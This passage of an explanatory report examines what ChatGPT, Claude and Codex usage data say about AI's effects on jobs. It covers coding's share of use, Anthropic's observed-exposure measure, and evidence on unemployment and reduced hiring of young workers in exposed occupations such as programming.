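The difference between counting messages and counting conversations probably doesn't help explain the gap. People who are debugging often paste in one error after another, so a coding conversation may well have more messages than a request for a recipe. If so, coding's share of ChatGPT use would be lower counted by conversations than by messages.

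Most of the remaining difference is probably due to who the users are. Anthropic advertises Claude as a coding model and warned in its first report that this might make coding overrepresented. Even within one product, coding's share depends heavily on the users. Appel and colleagues found that coding was over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and that countries with more use per person had more varied uses. Early adopters of a chatbot are often technical people, and later ones ask about sport and home repairs. By July 2025, ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults, so it had spread much further beyond early adopters than Claude had.

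Coding's share also depends on which products a study covers. Both the ChatGPT study and Anthropic's first report left out business accounts and the API, where a lot of professional programming happens. Someone whose employer pays for a coding agent may use it for hours every day and appear in neither study.

### Codex: a different product and a different unit

OpenAI has since published data on Codex, the coding agent it launched in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The paper compares Codex with ChatGPT on both active users and output tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates.

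| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users use Codex, but it produces 16.5% of individual users' output tokens. The average Codex user therefore generates more than 16 times as much output in Codex alone as the average individual user does in both products. The most common Codex tasks are related to software. If half of the Codex tokens went to such tasks, software work in Codex would make up about 8% of individual users' output and over 30% of organisations' output. The organisations' figure is much closer to Claude's third than 4.2% is, and it is based on data from the same company that published the 4.2%.

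Token counts can overstate how much work was done, though, because an agent that reads a codebase, makes an edit and reruns the tests several times generates a lot of text for one result. Message counts can understate it, because a one-line request can lead to work that would take a person a day. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that a model judged would take an experienced person over eight hours, up from 2.1% in December.

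Codex is also growing fastest outside software development. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that since August 2025, the number of non-developer users has increased 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations, both from a very small base. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers other than developers are about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Because this group is only a quarter the size of the rest of the user base, it would still add fewer people than the rest if it grew exactly three times as fast.

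Johnston and colleagues classify users by what they most often ask Codex to do, so an accountant who mostly writes scripts with it counts as a developer. They based these labels on activity in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. If people who had stopped using Codex by then got no label, the early counts are too low and the growth rates too high. The Next Web pointed out that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. OpenAI's own staff are an especially unusual sample because they have unlimited use and training sessions.

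Data on OpenAI's staff show that coding with AI can spread beyond programmers. Engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex.

### Does heavy use for coding mean programmers come first?

The argument that AI will affect programmers first because people use it most for coding holds only if coding is the largest use of AI, programmers are the people doing it, it covers much of their work, and heavy use changes their jobs.

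Whether coding is the largest use of AI depends on the product and how usage is measured. Coding is the largest use of Claude, and it may be the largest among OpenAI's business customers if usage is measured in tokens. In consumer ChatGPT in 2025, coding was far behind writing, even at work. Ranking jobs by usage in the consumer ChatGPT data would therefore put editors and copywriters ahead of programmers.

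People who use AI for a task may not work in the matching occupation. Requests to edit or critique text that the user supplied make up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, or about 1.9 billion a week, far too many to come mainly from professional editors. Most probably come from people editing an email or a report as a small part of another job, or outside work. Conversely, managers were 23% of the Claude users who answered an Anthropic survey in 2026, but Anthropic classed only 4% of sessions as management tasks. The managers were presumably using Claude for other things, perhaps including code. When Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by O\*NET work activity and linked them to users' occupations, making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data, from sales to education, so the activity alone gives little clue to the user's job.

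The assumption is more accurate for programmers. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey had computer and mathematical jobs, which is close to that group's share of Claude use. Among organisations for which Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, 88.3% of engineers' output tokens came from Codex. Codex's share for the average engineer was only 26.8%, because a minority used it very heavily and many didn't use it at all.

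An occupation's usage share is its share of AI messages, while its adoption rate is the share of its workers who use AI for their job. Suppose two occupations have 1,000 workers each. In one, 10 people each send 1,000 messages a week, and in the other, 500 people each send 10. The first occupation has two-thirds of the messages and an adoption rate of 1%, while the second has one-third and an adoption rate of 50%. A company that looks only at its logs would rank the first occupation higher, which is the wrong order for most questions about jobs.

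Surveys can measure adoption directly because they aren't limited to one company's product and also reach people who don't use AI. Handa and colleagues cite a Danish study that found half of workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT by late 2023. They also cite a US study from August 2024 that found 39% of working-age adults had used generative AI, but only about a quarter used it weekly. The US adoption rate therefore depends heavily on how adoption is defined. Unlike logs, surveys also rely on people's accounts of what they used AI for, which they may forget or prefer not to admit.

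Even a high adoption rate wouldn't show how much of a job AI does. In their first study, Handa and colleagues found some use of Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 4%. By February 2026, 49% of occupations had reached the one-quarter mark. The threshold for counting a task was low (15 conversations from five accounts in the first study), so a task can count even when nearly everyone in the occupation still does it without AI.

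The effect of AI use on jobs depends partly on how people use it. Anthropic distinguishes *automation*, in which a user hands over a whole task with little further input, from *augmentation*, in which the user and the AI work on it together. Automation made up 43% of Claude.ai conversations in the first report. It overtook augmentation in August 2025, with 49%, and fell back to 45% in November. These shares also depend on the model used to classify the conversations. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with an older model, automation came to 45% instead of 49%.

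API data gives more reason than chat data to expect that programmers will be affected early, because 77% of API use was automated in August 2025. Anthropic expects coding's move from chat to the API to signal "more imminent transformation" of the jobs involved. This is plausible, since software that calls Claude on its own needs less human attention than a chat does. But the automated share of API use fell sharply between November and February, while coding's share was growing.

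The label "automation" fits programming poorly. Anthropic counts "feedback loops" as automation, and in the first report nearly all of these were people debugging code. They ran a program, copied the error message back to Claude and tried again. These programmers were still spending working time testing Claude's code themselves.

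## Displacement: whether the most exposed jobs are losing workers

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or hiring in an occupation because AI does its work. Programmers could hand more of their work to AI than anyone else and still keep their jobs. It is hard to show that AI caused a loss, since employment also depends on interest rates, how many people firms hired a few years earlier, and how many graduates want the work. Economists therefore mostly compare occupations to see whether the more exposed ones have done worse since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

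### Observed exposure

In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a ranking of occupations for this kind of comparison. Their measure, *observed exposure*, combines the beta scores of Eloundou and colleagues with records of Claude use. A task counts only if a language model could feasibly speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It then gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if people work on it together with Claude. The occupation's score is

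$$C=\sum_t s_t\,a_t$$

where $s_t$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes and $a_t$ is its weight, which is 0 for a task that doesn't count.

The feasibility condition removes very little, because only 3% of Claude use goes to tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as infeasible. The usage condition removes many tasks that a language model could in theory speed up, such as authorising drug refills, which Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do.

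Computer programmers rank first, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers, at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have jobs that score zero.

The 75% doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of a programmer's job. If programmers spent half their time on tasks that people hand to Claude entirely, and half on tasks that people do together with Claude, the score would be

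$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$$

and programmers would still be involved in half the work. The score also doesn't depend on how many programmers use Claude, as long as each task sees enough use to count.

Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical measure. Programmers hardly affect this average because it weights occupations by employment, and they are only about 2% of the group. Part of the gap arises because the score gives collaborative use half weight. If people used Claude for every feasible task, but always as a collaborator, the group would score about 47%. The rest of the gap comes from tasks for which Massenkoff and McCrory saw too little use of Claude. People may be using another company's AI for those tasks, so the score partly measures which occupations Anthropic's products reach.

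### Unemployment among the most exposed

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs have an exposure score of zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the most exposed group has risen slightly relative to the zero-exposure group, but the change is not statistically significant.

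They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. It would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which that rate doubled from 3% to 6%, but it could easily miss a smaller rise. The exposed group is a quarter of the US workforce, or about 40 million people, so one percentage point is about 400,000 workers.

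An earlier study by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, also found little difference in unemployment. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, the study found no detectable difference on three of its five exposure measures, and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two. Massenkoff and McCrory's test probably couldn't have detected an effect that small.

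The Budget Lab at Yale studied the occupational mix, or how workers are divided among occupations. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations it affects should shrink relative to the rest. Brookings reported in 2025 that the mix had been broadly stable over the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. It was changing a little faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was in wide use, according to the lab's report as quoted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. In its mid-2026 update, the lab still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

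McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 after reviewing 18 months of Anthropic's research, writing that, so far, "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings of large job losses.

### Young workers

A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Unemployment figures measure this poorly. A graduate who can't find a first job may go back to school or take different work, and one who is counted as unemployed has no previous job to link them to an occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, this age group has started highly exposed jobs at a rate averaging 14% below the 2022 level. The drop is barely statistically significant and does not appear among workers over 25.

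The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. An August 2026 update with data through June, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), finds no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with young people's employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

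It helps to see where the 19% comes from. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx0.81$$

which is 19% short of parity. Nearly half of the gap is therefore growth in the less exposed jobs. It counts as a loss only if the exposed jobs would have grown equally fast without AI, and nobody can observe that.

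The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment. These findings are consistent with the Yale result because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so even a large fall in their hiring in some occupations would barely change the overall mix of occupations.

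### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

AI's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because ChatGPT came out while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply and after many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calls the timing of the decline "somewhat surprising", because the AI models of 2022 could do so little. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticise the *Canaries* paper in a study for the Economic Innovation Group. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, cited by Fortune (2026), attributes young people's difficulties to a job market with little hiring or firing.

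Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the first of these objections in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed jobs more. Their data on this are coarse and don't separate young workers from older ones. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which makes interest rates a less convincing explanation now than in 2023.

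On over-hiring, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and that the later decline took them below it. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where one would expect over-hiring to matter most.

In one version of their analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for changes in each firm's total employment, so that a firm that cuts all its staff equally doesn't count as evidence about AI. In that version, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits AI as the cause better, since the models were more capable by then. But after improvements to the data in August 2026, the results of this version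 depend more on how the analysis is set up.

Education may be the more serious problem. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for it. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so if graduates are struggling for some other reason, those jobs will look bad whether or not AI is involved. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to know how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of it, but the 19% shouldn't be read as an estimate of AI's effect.

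### Why an exposed job can keep its workers

Suppose AI halves the time that three quarters of a job takes. A piece of work that took an hour now takes

$$0.25+\frac{0.75}{2}=0.625\text{ hours}$$

so each worker produces 1.6 times as much. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, output per worker could rise only fourfold, because the remaining quarter would take as long as before. That quarter becomes the bottleneck.

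*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Anthropic's estimate that reading one week's output from the AI agents of one of its engineers would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb take the idea further with an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Say a program's value is the quality of its code, 0.8, times the quality of the decision about what to build, 0.5. If AI raises the quality of the code to 1, improving the decision from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the program's value instead of 0.08, so the human part of the job has become more valuable. Citing Gans and Goldfarb, Massenkoff and McCrory write that if jobs work this way, employment may not react until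 AI has reached every task to some degree. They also cite Hampole and colleagues, who argue that high average exposure lowers demand for workers, but that concentration of the exposure in a few tasks can offset this effect.

Whether an occupation shrinks also depends on how much more of its output people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price falls in proportion to the labour needed, and $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price), employment changes by a factor of

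$$1.6^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

With the same exposure, about 21% of the jobs disappear if the elasticity is 0.5, while employment stays the same if it is 1 and grows by 26% if it is 1.5.

Neither argument means that everyone in an occupation is safe. The remaining tasks may need experience that new workers don't have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and has risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

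### Programmers and software developers

US statistics treat computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Programmers mostly write and fix code to someone else's design, while developers also work out what the software should do and how its parts fit together. AI writes code for both, but official projections show employment falling for programmers and rising for developers.

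The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of programmers will fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, TechInformed reports. The bureau projects growth of about 15% for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers as a group. It counted about 120,000 programmers and about 1.9 million people in the developer group in 2024, so the projections amount to a loss of roughly 7,000 programmer jobs and a gain of roughly 285,000 in the developer group. The claim that AI will affect programmers first could be true of that small occupation but misleading about software work in general.

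Observed exposure explains little of this contrast. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while beta alone has no such relationship. At that rate, even the full 75 points of exposure would account for only 4.5 of the 21 points between the two projections. The projections also aren't strong evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past forecasts got the direction right but added little beyond extending earlier trends, and the number of programmers was already shrinking long before ChatGPT.

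Despite the favourable projection, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "precipitous decline" in young developers' employment, which they attribute to several causes. The occupation could still grow overall if firms want more software but prefer experienced people to direct the AI that writes it.

Companies do seem to have unmet demand for software. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes about 100 AI-built programs that Anthropic learned of in interviews with its customers. About 80% automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software. But employees in sales, operations and finance built some of these tools themselves, so demand for software can grow a lot without firms hiring developers to meet it.

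### What employers report

Anthropic has also studied its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior people now fill a smaller share of the company's technical positions. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the full report, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff after early 2025. In an internal survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

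These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of employees, and the junior share of technical staff fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. But for every 100 employees it had before, Anthropic had about 13 junior technical staff ($100\times0.61\times0.21$), and it now has about 24 ($300\times0.56\times0.14$), so the number of juniors seems to have nearly doubled. Without that growth, the same change in shares would have meant fewer junior jobs.

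Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it has cheap access to its own models and an interest in showing that they work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and the framing of its report, when the company was expected to list on the stock market.

In 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude, Anthropic's researchers heard of few layoffs but a lot of reduced hiring (*Working with AI*, 2026). According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), about two-thirds of the firms said they were hiring less because of AI, ten said they were hiring more, and only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise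 have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One firm cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent took over the checking.

A job that a firm planned but never advertised doesn't appear in layoff figures and has little effect on unemployment figures. US statistics would also miss some of the contractor cuts Faisal describes, because many of the contractors were offshore. The interviews therefore suggest how AI could reduce employment without being detected by the tests that have found no effect. They can't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose the firms for variety and all of them were its customers. Interviewees also had to guess how many workers they would have hired without AI.

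### What workers expect

Workers in the most exposed jobs worry more about AI. In Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users in December 2025, people in the top quarter of observed exposure mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year. People in more exposed jobs gave higher figures for both, but people in less exposed jobs expected about the same increase. A software engineer and a construction manager, for example, expected similar progress from different starting points. If the respondents are right, less exposed jobs will later become as exposed as software jobs are today, and the ranking of occupations won't change much in the meantime.

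The answer options could hide a difference, though. Respondents chose from five bands, and anyone already in the highest, "nearly all", couldn't report an increase. The sample also included only people who use Claude fairly often, and construction managers who do are probably not typical of their occupation.

Respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The payroll data suggest that young workers have so far been hurt mainly by reduced hiring rather than by losing jobs they already had.
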